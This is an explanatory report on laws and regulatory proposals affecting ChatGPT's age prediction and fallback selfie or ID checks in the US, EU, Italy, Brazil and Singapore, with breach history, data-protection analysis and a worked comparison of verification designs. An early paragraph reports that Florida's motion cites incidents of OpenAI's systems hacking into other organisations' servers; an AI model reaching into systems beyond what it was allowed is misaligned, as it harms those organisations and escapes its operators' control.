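On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The injunction would stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence.

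Besides concerns about children, the request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organisations' servers, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. A court could accept his concerns about hacking without deciding whether age prediction works.

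CaraComp's *Age Verification Florida* (2026) describes the motion as also pushing OpenAI towards stronger age checks, and found no ruling by 3 October. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has a commercial interest in such checks. It adds that the motion cites research linking teenagers' heavier use of ChatGPT with loneliness. This link doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely, since lonely teenagers may use it more.

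An order barring minors would require much more of age prediction than its current use does. In the example of 1,000 accounts, 12 minors would keep using a service they were barred from, and 45 adults would lose all access to ChatGPT until they proved their age. The software's delay of up to two weeks would also be hard to defend, because a 13-year-old could use the service during that time. OpenAI would probably need a selfie, a document or a reliable age signal before a new user's first conversation.

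Uthmeier is also backing a proposed state law, the Safe Screens Act. According to a second CaraComp article, from late October, the act would extend age checks to chatbots, restrict features that simulate companionship for minors, and allow penalties of $50,000. At that time, the proposal had not become law and did not specify the technical details of the check.

### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

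Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The version they introduced would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require every chatbot user to have an account with a verified age. A company could use government ID or another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors, but not a birth date that the user types in. Inferring age from behaviour might qualify if it were reliable enough, but a new user would need a check before there was any behaviour to analyse.

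When California proposed its age-check rules in May 2026, its Department of Justice stated in the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that no comparable federal statute or regulation existed. Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump revived the effort that December with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to replace conflicting ones.

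Under that order, the proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety, so the order is a weak reason for OpenAI to delay preparing for Adam's Law. The order also can't repeal a state law by itself. SB 1119 does allow for a future conflict, since it does not require a company to violate federal law.

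## Judging it in the European Union and other countries

No EU law in force specifies how chatbots must check ages. From January 2027, however, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to minors, and it could present age prediction as one way to reduce them. A draft law called the KIDS Act would add duties specifically for chatbots.

### The late launch in Europe

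When OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, it delayed the system in the EU for some weeks "to account for regional requirements", but didn't name those requirements. Data protection law is the most likely one, because it limits how companies may profile their users. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* says only that the system "will come to the EU soon".

Age prediction had evidently reached Europe by November. In a help article, OpenAI tells users in Italy that it will stop predicting their age once they verify it with Persona, which makes sense only if it predicts ages there. If OpenAI kept to its January schedule, age prediction launched in Europe in February or March.

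### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

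The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* summarises the additional duties that the designation requires OpenAI to meet by January 2027. The company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. Article 35 of the DSA mentions age verification and parental controls as possible measures but requires neither. OpenAI can therefore rely on age prediction if it can persuade the Commission that the method works well enough. If OpenAI fails to reduce the risks adequately, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

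It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Suppose a 15-year-old asks it whether he might be depressed. Because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, the duties apply if it searches the web for an answer, but they may not if it answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" that a risk assessment has to include. That would be a sensible reading, since the boy types into the same box either way and may not notice whether ChatGPT searched.

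The designation may do more to reveal how well age prediction works than to change it. An independent auditor must examine OpenAI's compliance every year, and OpenAI must publish the audit report and its risk assessment, although it can remove confidential information. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request data to study whether OpenAI's safety measures are adequate. If OpenAI names age prediction as one of those measures, a researcher could ask what share of minors the system misses at each age. If OpenAI resisted, it would have to give a legal reason.

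### When the Commission expects verification

The DSA's main rule on children, Article 28, covers online platforms, which are services that publish what their users post. It requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security (quoted in Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The DSA treats search engines as a separate category, so ChatGPT's August designation as a search engine doesn't bring it under Article 28. Parts of ChatGPT where users publish to everyone, such as the store for custom chatbots, could arguably count as online platforms.

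In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28. They aren't binding, and they discuss chatbots mainly as features inside other platforms. They are still the best available evidence of what the Commission would consider a good age check on ChatGPT. The method they recommend depends on the risk:

| Situation | Recommended check |
|---|---|
| The platform offers pornography or gambling | Verification |
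| EU or national law sets a minimum age | Verification |
| The platform's own terms admit only adults because of the risks | Verification |
| The platform's own terms set a lower minimum age because of the risks | Estimation can be enough |
| The platform has medium risks that milder measures can't reduce | Estimation can be enough |

OpenAI's shelved adult mode would have needed age verification under these guidelines, since the company planned to offer it only to adults. Age estimation could be enough for ordinary ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13. But the estimate would have to distinguish 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, and age prediction only estimates whether a user is under 18.

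The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035*, issued in April 2026, divides age assurance into self-declaration, estimation and verification, so inferring age from behaviour can qualify only as estimation. AVPA, the trade association for companies that sell age checks, reads the guidelines as preferring verification but tolerating inference "at this time".

The EU may not always accept age estimation in place of verification. The guidelines allow it as a stopgap when no suitable verification method is readily available, but the Commission is now promoting an app that would provide one. Once most Europeans can use the app, a company will find it harder to argue that it had to rely on an estimate.

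OpenAI's fallback check also might not count as verification under the April recommendation, which describes verification as relying on "electronic identification means". That term may not include a photograph of a passport. The 2025 guidelines define verification more broadly, so a document check through Persona should satisfy them.

### The Commission's five criteria

Under the guidelines, platforms should consider the accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination of any method they use. The guidelines set no maximum error rate. Most of these criteria resemble Ofcom's and raise the same doubts about age prediction. The main addition is non-intrusiveness. The software could probably estimate age better by analysing more of what a user writes, but that would make it more intrusive.

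Article 28 also protects privacy by not requiring platforms to process additional personal data just to find out whether a user is a minor, as King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* points out. This may favor inference, because OpenAI already has the chats. However, the European Commission also warns that age assurance should not give companies a new way to profile people, and inferring someone's age from months of conversation is hard to distinguish from profiling.

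The DSA leaves most companies free to choose their method, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the European Commission has begun to challenge their choices. In a reply to the European Parliament, the Commission (2026) lists proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, partly over their lack of effective age verification. These cases show that a pornography site can't rely on self-declaration, but they are much less informative about a chatbot that is open to teenagers and adjusts its answers for them.

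### How the EU app proves age

The Commission has published the design and source code of an age-verification app, which member states and companies can adapt. Each country can release it as a separate app or build it into its European Digital Identity Wallet, a free phone app for storing official documents. For a 19-year-old student in Lisbon, it would work like this:

1. She installs the app and proves her age once, for example with her national electronic ID.
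2. An approved organisation issues a digital proof that she is over 18, which the app stores on her phone.
3. A website asks whether she is over 18.
4. The app answers yes, without sending her name or birth date.
5. The website checks that the organisation behind the proof is on a list kept by the Commission.

A public or private organisation can issue the proof. It learns her age when it does so but should not learn which websites she visits. To prevent tracking, the Commission recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The website can then confirm that her proof is valid without receiving a code that would identify her on other sites.

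The app would be a more private fallback check than the current one. After a check by Persona, OpenAI receives the user's date of birth or an estimate of her age, whereas the app would confirm only that she is an adult. She still wouldn't be anonymous to OpenAI, which already has her email address and conversations.

However, the app, like the present fallback check, would miss a minor whom the software classifies as an adult, unless OpenAI asked every user for proof of age before giving them the adult version. Even then, a 15-year-old could borrow his adult sister's unlocked phone, and some adults without a smartphone or suitable ID would be stuck in the teen version.

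Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain began testing the app in July 2025. In April 2026 the Commission expected a handful of countries to release their first national versions within months. It recommended that all member states offer one by 31 December 2026, but the recommendation isn't binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*, it is still unclear whether using such tools will be voluntary or mandatory. OpenAI's help article mentions only Persona, not this app.

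### Proposals for an EU-wide minimum age

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set the same age limits for social media and video-sharing accounts in every member state. European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents this as a way to replace diverging national rules. The limits are:

| Age | Access to social media and video-sharing platforms |
|---|---|
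| Under 13 | No account. From age 3, up to an hour a day of child-friendly video through a parent's account |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and manages, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with protective settings |

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states have to approve it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and they could change it considerably.

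National attempts to set an age limit show why the Commission wants a common rule. Austria's government planned a minimum age of 14 for social media. France passed a ban for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck it down. According to Inside Privacy, the council found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and that lawmakers hadn't provided enough privacy safeguards for the age checks it would require. The Commission says a country may set a minimum age but may not add its own age-verification duties for platforms, because the DSA already covers them.

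The KIDS Act would accept some inference for existing social media accounts. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that platforms could skip the check if they had "high certainty" that the owner was old enough, for example because of the date the account was opened or a credit card on file. They would have six months to establish everyone else's age and would then have to deactivate any account whose owner's age they couldn't determine. As in Britain, the rules would favour hard facts over patterns of behaviour and count doubt against the user.

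### What the KIDS Act would change for ChatGPT

The proposal regulates how chatbots behave towards minors but sets no minimum age for chatbots. Its Article 14 covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). These systems must not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Their makers must assess the risks before release, and all but small companies must keep monitoring them afterwards.

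ChatGPT for Teens already has rules against romantic language and emotional dependence, so this part of the proposed Kids Act would require OpenAI to show that those rules work. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saying that the act reverses the burden of proof. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as they can under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

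The limit on memory would be a bigger change. By default, a chatbot could use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones only where safety required it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the previous evening, which would be dangerous to forget. Age prediction may need the same exception, because it also uses a minor's past conversations to decide how ChatGPT should respond in later ones. OpenAI could reasonably call that a safety measure.

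This rule would also make it more serious to miss a minor. In the example of 1,000 accounts, the 12 minors with the adult version would have memory turned on, contrary to the default the law sets for minors. Dreyer reads the draft as making its design duties the default for all users. If the final law keeps this, a new account would presumably start without memory until OpenAI had some evidence of the owner's age. OpenAI currently seems to start new accounts with memory on.

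The draft's standard for that evidence could also change. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the proposal extends age checks to AI services and treats identity wallets as the long-term method. That would leave age inference with a temporary or supporting role.

Some critics think the Commission is going too far. Schmon (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF, argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the act will put services behind age gates and weaken everyone's privacy. This objection is strongest for chatbots that must establish a user's age before they can remember anything. An adult who wants a chatbot to recall last week's conversation would have to prove her age or let software analyse her behaviour.

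In October 2025, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 to use social media and AI companions without parental consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. If lawmakers add such a limit and define "companion" broadly enough to include ChatGPT, OpenAI would need to check whether users are at least 16, which age prediction doesn't do.

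### Italy's stricter check

In Italy, Persona may ask for both a live selfie and a government ID, which makes it harder for a minor to use an older person's ID. OpenAI gives no legal reason for mentioning Italy separately.

The best explanation is probably OpenAI's history with the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT had no check to keep out children under 13. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month. One of the Garante's conditions for lifting the order was a plan for an age-verification system that would exclude children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, again partly over age checks, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

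The Garante's conditions didn't require both a selfie and a document. OpenAI may have chosen to ask for both because it had already been in trouble in Italy and wanted a check that would be hard to criticise. Italy's rules for pornography sites are a less likely reason, since they don't apply to a general chatbot that restricts explicit content.

Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence also requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Age prediction doesn't address this rule, because an estimate that a user is under 18 doesn't show whether the user is under 14. The stricter fallback check doesn't help, because users take it only if they want to leave the teen version.

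### Brazil and Singapore

Brazil has one of the broadest child-protection laws for online services. Its Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (Law 15.211 of 2025), which took effect in March 2026, covers technology products that children are likely to use, including those not designed for them, such as ChatGPT.

Services that offer material unsuitable for under-18s must use "reliable" age verification each time someone accesses it, and the law expressly rules out self-declaration. It neither names inference as an acceptable method nor excludes it. OpenAI could argue that a well-tested estimate is reliable, but new accounts would pose the same problem as under Australia's codes. For ordinary conversations, the law calls for an experience suited to the user's age, which age prediction is better able to provide.

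The Brazilian law also lets social networks use inference. They can ask for further proof if there are well-founded signs that a child is operating an account against the age rules. OpenAI could do the same when a user with an adult birth date says she is 13.

In Singapore, a code of practice from the media regulator, in effect since March 2025, requires the largest app stores to keep under-18s from downloading apps meant for adults. The stores must establish a user's age or age range with reasonable accuracy, and they may verify or estimate it, including with AI. This leaves more room for inferring age than Brazil's wording does, and a store with years of a user's purchases and account activity has better data for that than ChatGPT has on a new user.

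That check doesn't use OpenAI's own estimate of a user's age. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so the code shouldn't stop a Singaporean teenager from downloading it. If OpenAI added erotica and the app became adults-only, the store would have to block teenagers from downloading it, even if age prediction could accurately separate them from adults inside the app. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason to offer the erotica separately, so that teenagers could keep using the ordinary version.

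## The fallback check: selfies, identity documents and privacy

An adult whom age prediction mistakenly places in the teen version of ChatGPT can usually leave it by proving their age to Persona, the identity-checking company that OpenAI uses. This fallback check requires a selfie or an identity document, which most users don't have to provide when their age is predicted instead.

### What the student has to do

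The 19-year-old student whom ChatGPT moved into the teen version because of her algebra revision opens her account settings and selects "Verify age". Persona then asks her for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

If Persona takes only a selfie, its software first checks the lighting, the sharpness of the picture and the size of the user's face. It then sends the picture to Persona's servers, where a neural network estimates the user's age. The estimate doesn't require the user's identity.

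If Persona asks for a document, she uploads a photo of her passport, driving licence or other valid government ID. It must show her full name, birth date and face, but OpenAI says she may cover the ID number. Persona reads the birth date and, if it also has a selfie, compares her face with the photo on the document.

OpenAI receives the user's birth date or estimated age, but not the selfie or document. It only needs to know that the user is over 18 to lift the restrictions. Persona's *Verifying Age* describes a reusable proof that would show only this, but OpenAI doesn't mention offering it.

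Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI seems to have chosen this period, because Persona lets each client decide how long to keep such data, up to three years. Persona's chief executive, Song (2026), says in *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices* that the company advises clients to delete the data immediately unless a regulation requires them to keep it.

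OpenAI's deletion promise covers only the selfie and the document. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona's software can also collect phone numbers, IP addresses and details that identify a device. OpenAI doesn't say whether Persona collects these from ChatGPT users or when it would delete them.

### Liveness detection and the challenge age

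A 15-year-old could try to pass a selfie check by holding a photo of his father up to the camera. Liveness detection software checks whether a real person is in front of the lens. *Age Estimation*, by Yoti, another company that sells age checks, describes software that examines the texture and edges of a face and its surroundings, as well as their depth, which a printed photo lacks.

Liveness software typically returns a confidence score, and the company using it sets the passing score. This creates the same trade-off as in age prediction. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* explains that a setting that accepts more real users generally rejects fewer fakes.

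Liveness detection can't show that the person in front of the camera owns the account. If a boy's adult brother poses for the selfie, the face is real and adult. Asking for a document as well stops the boy from using a borrowed passport on his own, but his brother can still provide both the passport and the selfie. Once the account passes the check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on it, so the mistake won't be caught that way later.

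The second safeguard is a challenge age, the buffer above 18 that Ofcom looks for in face scans. Persona generally recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years, so its software would have to estimate a user's age at about 21 before accepting that she is over 18.

The next table shows how a challenge age changes who passes. It assumes errors form a bell curve around the true age and uses Persona's reported average errors of about 1.8 years for teenagers and people aged 18 to 20, and 3.6 years for people aged 25 and over.

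| True age | Pass with no margin | Pass with a challenge age of 21 | Pass with a challenge age of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17½ | 41% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 19½ | 75% | 25% | Under 1% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 98% | 86% |

A three-year margin stops most 17-year-olds, but it also rejects three in four adults of the student's age. These young adults are probably the adults age prediction most often restricts by mistake, so many of the people who need the selfie check won't be able to pass it. OpenAI has not published the challenge age it uses.

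A margin also can't protect against extreme errors. In the Australian trial, Persona's software estimated a 15-year-old's age as 62, which would have passed any sensible challenge age. Persona reports that 0% of under-18s passed a challenge age of 25, so the 0% must be rounded or come from a different test.

### Who can't pass, and what they can do

A young adult who fails the selfie check would need an identity document. Persona suggests that its clients ask for one when the estimated age is close to the cutoff, such as 18.1. Someone with a passport can do this, but some adults have no photo ID, or only a kind that Persona doesn't accept in their country.

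Other people may have trouble with the selfie itself. Software sometimes can't produce any estimate from an image, which NIST, the US standards institute, counts as a separate kind of failure. In the Australian trial, Persona's average error was 1.95 years for people with the darkest skin and 1.39 for those with the lightest. The darkest group had only 206 samples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Larger errors mean that more adults wrongly fail and more minors wrongly pass.

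OpenAI tells users without a camera to try another device, or to use an ID if they can't take a selfie at all. An ID alone may not be enough in Italy, where Persona may require both an ID and a selfie.

An adult who can't or won't complete the check can keep using ChatGPT for Teens, though this may not apply to someone who receives OpenAI's notice that verification is required. People can also email OpenAI, but its help article doesn't describe a human review of a failed check.

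OpenAI could help many of these people by offering other checks that Persona already sells, which use credit cards, mobile phone accounts or email addresses. OpenAI mentions only selfies and government IDs, but Ofcom lists all three of these other types as capable of proving that someone is over 18.

### What each method exposes

In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the system wrongly restricts 45 adults, so at most 45 adults have a reason to send Persona a selfie or identity document. At the strictest setting, that number rises to 135. A company that sets its threshold to catch more minors therefore also leads more adults to send selfies or IDs. If OpenAI checked every adult instead, all 900 would have to send one.

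In exchange, OpenAI has to analyse the activity of almost everyone else, including what they talk about. The conversations would exist anyway, so age prediction may add little more data than a score and some topic labels. But using conversations to estimate age is new, and a woman asking about her divorce might not expect it. Age prediction also gives OpenAI a reason to keep records of people's activity for longer.

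A driving licence is much more useful to a thief than an age score, though it contains nothing about what its owner asks ChatGPT. It shows the owner's face and birth date, which she can't change as she could a stolen password. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, who notes that people commonly use licences to prove their identity when they open new lines of credit. He also warns that stolen licences could endanger people fleeing domestic violence.

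### Documents that hackers have already stolen

The closest precedent for ChatGPT's fallback check is a breach at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users from 5CA, a customer service supplier. Discord described the breach in October 2025. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that the IDs came from users who had appealed decisions about their age.

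A wrongly restricted ChatGPT user is in the same position as those Discord users. Persona's deletion rule would protect a document sent through Persona's check, but not a passport photo that the user emailed to OpenAI's support staff.

A much larger breach came to light in September 2026. A dark web service called Nexus offered what it said were scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The journalist Brian Krebs found his own licence there and traced the scans to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis dispensaries. IDScan acknowledged an incident in a notice dated 4 September (Markovic, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web*).

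The 153 million figure is the sellers' count of licence records, not a confirmed number of people. IDScan told Illinois's attorney general that preliminary estimates put the number of people affected at 13 to 15 million (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Krebs's searches supported the sellers' count, since a blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each.

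Both numbers could be right if IDScan had scanned the average customer's licence 10 to 12 times. That is plausible for regular visitors to a dispensary but seems high for people who rent a car once a year. IDScan's estimate could also be too low. The company hasn't explained how it reached the figure, and it says it hasn't seen all the stolen data.

The records that Krebs traced came from checks made in person, so they don't prove that online age checks leaked. But IDScan also sells age verification to online companies, and the danger is the same there. The supplier had kept copies of documents after it no longer needed them to check someone's age. According to *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026), Krebs has since counted over two dozen firms in this business that keep the scans, many by default. Their clients often have to pay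 extra to avoid this.

Deleting documents quickly reduces the number a thief can steal, but not to zero. Suppose 20,000 people a day send a supplier their ID. A thief who has access for a day would find about 140,000 documents if the supplier deletes each one after seven days, and about 22 million if it keeps them for three years.

IDScan says the thieves had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026. A thief with access to the hypothetical supplier for that long could copy about 3.2 million documents as they arrived, even with the seven-day rule.

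### Persona's security incident

In February 2026, outside researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's code on a publicly accessible test site. The files included source maps, which can be used to recover readable code from the compressed version that runs in a web browser. There is no evidence that this security incident exposed users' selfies or documents.

In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), writes that the site held no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in compressed form. An engineer set up the site on 4 February. Persona took it down on 16 February, 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' findings. Harris admits that the company had no clear policy on publishing such files from test sites.

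In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc, one of the researchers, wrote that Persona's chief executive emailed within a day, asked to talk and made no legal threat. The researchers were more concerned about what the code could do, and counted 269 possible checks, including some that compare faces with watchlists. Persona replied that these are options for different clients, such as banks, and that no client uses them all.

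OpenAI hasn't published a list of the checks it uses. Persona later paid Trail of Bits, a security firm, to review its source code. The firm found no evidence that Persona sends facial data to financial or law enforcement databases. This only partly answers the wider worries, because the reviewers had no access to clients' data, and Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code.

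### What data protection law requires

The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, each known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both require a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. Wiggin (2024) reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers "legal obligation" and "legitimate interest" the most relevant bases for age assurance.

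A pornography site can rely on legal obligation, because the Online Safety Act requires it to check ages. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on that basis, because it probably doesn't have to run a highly effective check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Legitimate interest is a better fit, and requires a legitimate purpose, data use necessary for that purpose, and a balance that respects users' rights.

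Protecting teenagers is clearly a legitimate purpose, but it is harder to show that analysing what people talk about is necessary for it. OpenAI would struggle to justify that analysis if it could find almost as many minors using only stated ages and hours of activity. It could settle the question by testing the software with and without conversation topics and publishing both error rates.

When a company uses people's data on the legal basis of legitimate interest, they can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. OpenAI accepts objections to age prediction by email, which suggests that it relies on this basis, though its help article doesn't name a legal basis. A 15-year-old could object too, because the right belongs to the child. OpenAI would presumably reply that protecting him is a compelling reason. A 40-year-old has a better case, but OpenAI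 can't be sure he is 40 without another check.

ICO's *Age assurance* allows companies to infer users' ages by profiling their interests or language if they weigh the risks against the benefits, avoid discrimination and make the method accurate enough. However, ICO's *Age assurance for the Children's code* lists large-scale profiling and "invisible processing" among the high risks to children. Age prediction arguably involves both, since most users never see it at work. A company that creates such risks must assess them in writing.

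The regulator is more sceptical of using inference to keep children out altogether. *New guidance on age assurance for online businesses*, a summary by the law firm FSP, reports that the ICO doesn't currently consider profiling effective for this purpose, and that a company generally has no lawful basis for using the data of children below its own minimum age. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so moving a ten-year-old to the teen version gives him some protection, but OpenAI would still generally have no lawful basis for using his data.

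Some data has extra legal protection, including information about health, religion and sexuality. An age model would probably be using such data if it recorded that a user asked about depression, but probably not if it recorded only the topic "homework". OpenAI says it looks at "general topics" but doesn't list them.

Facial data has this protection when software uses it to identify someone. In 2021 Yoti argued that the protection doesn't apply to estimating age from a face, because the software doesn't recognise the person, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech*. If Yoti is right, the student's selfie is protected when Persona compares her face with her passport photo, but not when it only estimates her age.

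EU authorities have said less about inferring people's ages. The European Commission has warned that age assurance should not become a new way to profile people, and that warning applies directly to inference. Italy's data protection authority has taken the toughest action against OpenAI over children's ages, but that was before age prediction existed, so it hasn't ruled on the method.

### The civil-liberties case against age checks

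Some critics reject both document checks and age inference. Molly Buckley of the digital rights group EFF called the choice "a lose-lose scenario" in a June 2026 Techdirt article about social media bans for young people. Most of her argument applies to chatbots too.

Her argument starts from the sensitivity of IDs and facial data, which people can't easily change after a leak. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, goes further and concludes from the IDScan breach that "there is no safe age verification". He cites a 2025 paper by the law professor Eric Goldman, which he calls the definitive account of why all these technologies are serious privacy risks, whatever their makers promise.

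Designers of newer checks reply that the risk depends on who receives the data. Ofcom, for example, accepts checks through the user's bank. The bank already has her birth date, so the check needn't create another copy of her passport. The EU's app confirms that someone is over 18 without passing on a name or birth date. Arlazarov (2026), who works in the identity industry, argues in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* that suppliers should receive and store less data.

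These designs address much of the objection about breaches. Masnick is right that every check carries some risk, but a breach that reveals only that an account belongs to an adult does far less harm than one that exposes 13 million licences. Both designs still require someone to establish the user's age from reliable records, and people without a bank account or suitable ID may be unable to use them.

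Buckley argues that a legal duty to infer ages would give social media companies another reason to keep collecting behavioural data, much of which they collect to target advertisements. This objection is less persuasive for ChatGPT, which has to process questions to answer them, but it is a fair objection to keeping months of activity records after the conversations have served their purpose. The ICO's requirements on necessity and storage restrict such retention in principle, though users can't easily check whether a company follows them.

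She also argues that errors will block some people from lawful speech and discourage others from seeking it. An adult in the teen version of ChatGPT can still ask about most subjects, so the harm is smaller than that of losing a social media account. The harm is greater for someone who wants to discuss a sensitive subject and won't link a passport to the account. Regulators have tried to reduce this harm through appeals and alternatives to government ID. The US Supreme Court accepted some burden on adults when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites.

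Buckley's last objection is that governments will extend any age-check system to more kinds of speech once it exists. Events support her, since lawmakers began with pornography, moved on to social media and are now writing rules for chatbots. A check that reveals only an age band doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a cheap and private check is easier to require everywhere. Legislatures and courts would have to limit which services may demand proof of age.

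## Combining inference with stronger checks

ChatGPT's selfie and document check usually helps only adults who were wrongly restricted, because OpenAI doesn't prompt minors to verify their age if its software mistakes them for adults. A company can change this by asking different people for proof of age, even if its software gets no better at telling minors from adults.

### Three designs for the same 1,000 accounts

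The example of 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors, shows how much this choice matters. Two more invented assumptions are that half of the minors asked for proof attempt the check and that 5% of those attempts wrongly succeed, perhaps because an older brother takes the selfie.

The company could use any of these designs:

- **A, check on appeal:** Software estimates everyone's age, and only people who want to leave the teen version take the check. This is roughly how ChatGPT works.
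- **B, check everyone:** Nobody gets adult content without passing the check, and the company doesn't use inference.
- **C, check unless sure:** Everyone starts in the teen version. The software moves an account to the adult version only if it is very sure that the owner is an adult, and everyone else has to pass the check.

| | A: check on appeal | B: check everyone | C: check unless sure |
|---|---|---|---|
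| Minors the software wrongly clears | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Minors who would need to pass the check | 88 | 100 | 97 |
| Minors who attempt it (half) | 44 | 50 | 48.5 |
| Minors who pass it (5% of attempts) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| **Minors with adult access** | **14.2** | **2.5** | **5.4** |
| **Adults who need to prove their age** | **45** | **Up to 900** | **270** |

The 270 adults are 30% of all adults in the example. In the simple model behind the earlier error table, software that misses 3% of minors would fail to clear only about 17% of adults. The example uses a higher figure because adults whose accounts are too new or too little used for a confident estimate would also be checked.

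If the service checks all users unless it is sure of their age, rather than only those who appeal, it keeps about nine more minors out of the adult version and asks 225 more adults for proof of age, or about 26 adults per minor. If it checked everyone, it would keep out only three more minors and could ask another 630 adults for proof, or more than 200 per minor.

These results depend on how good the check is. If no minor could pass it, checking on appeal would leave 12 minors with adult access, compared with three under checking unless sure and none under checking everyone. If 20% of attempts succeeded, the totals would be about 21, 13 and 10. Improving the selfie check therefore helps proportionally less under checking on appeal than under checking everyone, which relies on the check entirely.

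The share of minors who attempt the check will also vary. In *Age Assurance Online*, Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) point out that minors may have less reason to get around age checks if the restrictions don't spoil the service for them. A share of half may be too high for a chatbot that mainly adds homework reminders, and too low for one that offers adults erotica. If every minor tried, about 16 would have adult access under checking on appeal, eight under checking unless sure and five under checking everyone.

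Survey evidence doesn't settle these assumptions. In an Ofcom survey, 16% of UK children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round age checks such as face scans, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. The 5% is a share of children, not of attempts, and some children may not have wanted to admit getting round a check.

The table also leaves out the waiting time. If 40 of the 100 minors enter an adult birth date, checking on appeal gives all 40 the adult version on the first day, and the software can take up to two weeks to identify most of them. Under checking unless sure, all 900 adults start in the teen version and have to either wait for an estimate or take the check.

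### Which laws each design suits

Checking on appeal suits laws that don't require a company to establish a user's age before offering the ordinary service. Examples are California's SB 243, which protects users the company knows are minors, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets OpenAI choose how to reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function. Checking on appeal could also be enough under Australia's chatbot codes if its safeguards keep ChatGPT out of the highest risk tier.

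Checking everyone suits laws about specific adult material, such as the UK's pornography duty and the top tier of the Australian codes. A company can check only the people who request that material, so it may ask far fewer than 900 adults. Ofcom found that a low proportion of users completed a check on the five social media services that work this way. Texas's law on pornography websites is stricter about the method, so a company there would probably need to check documents rather than selfies.

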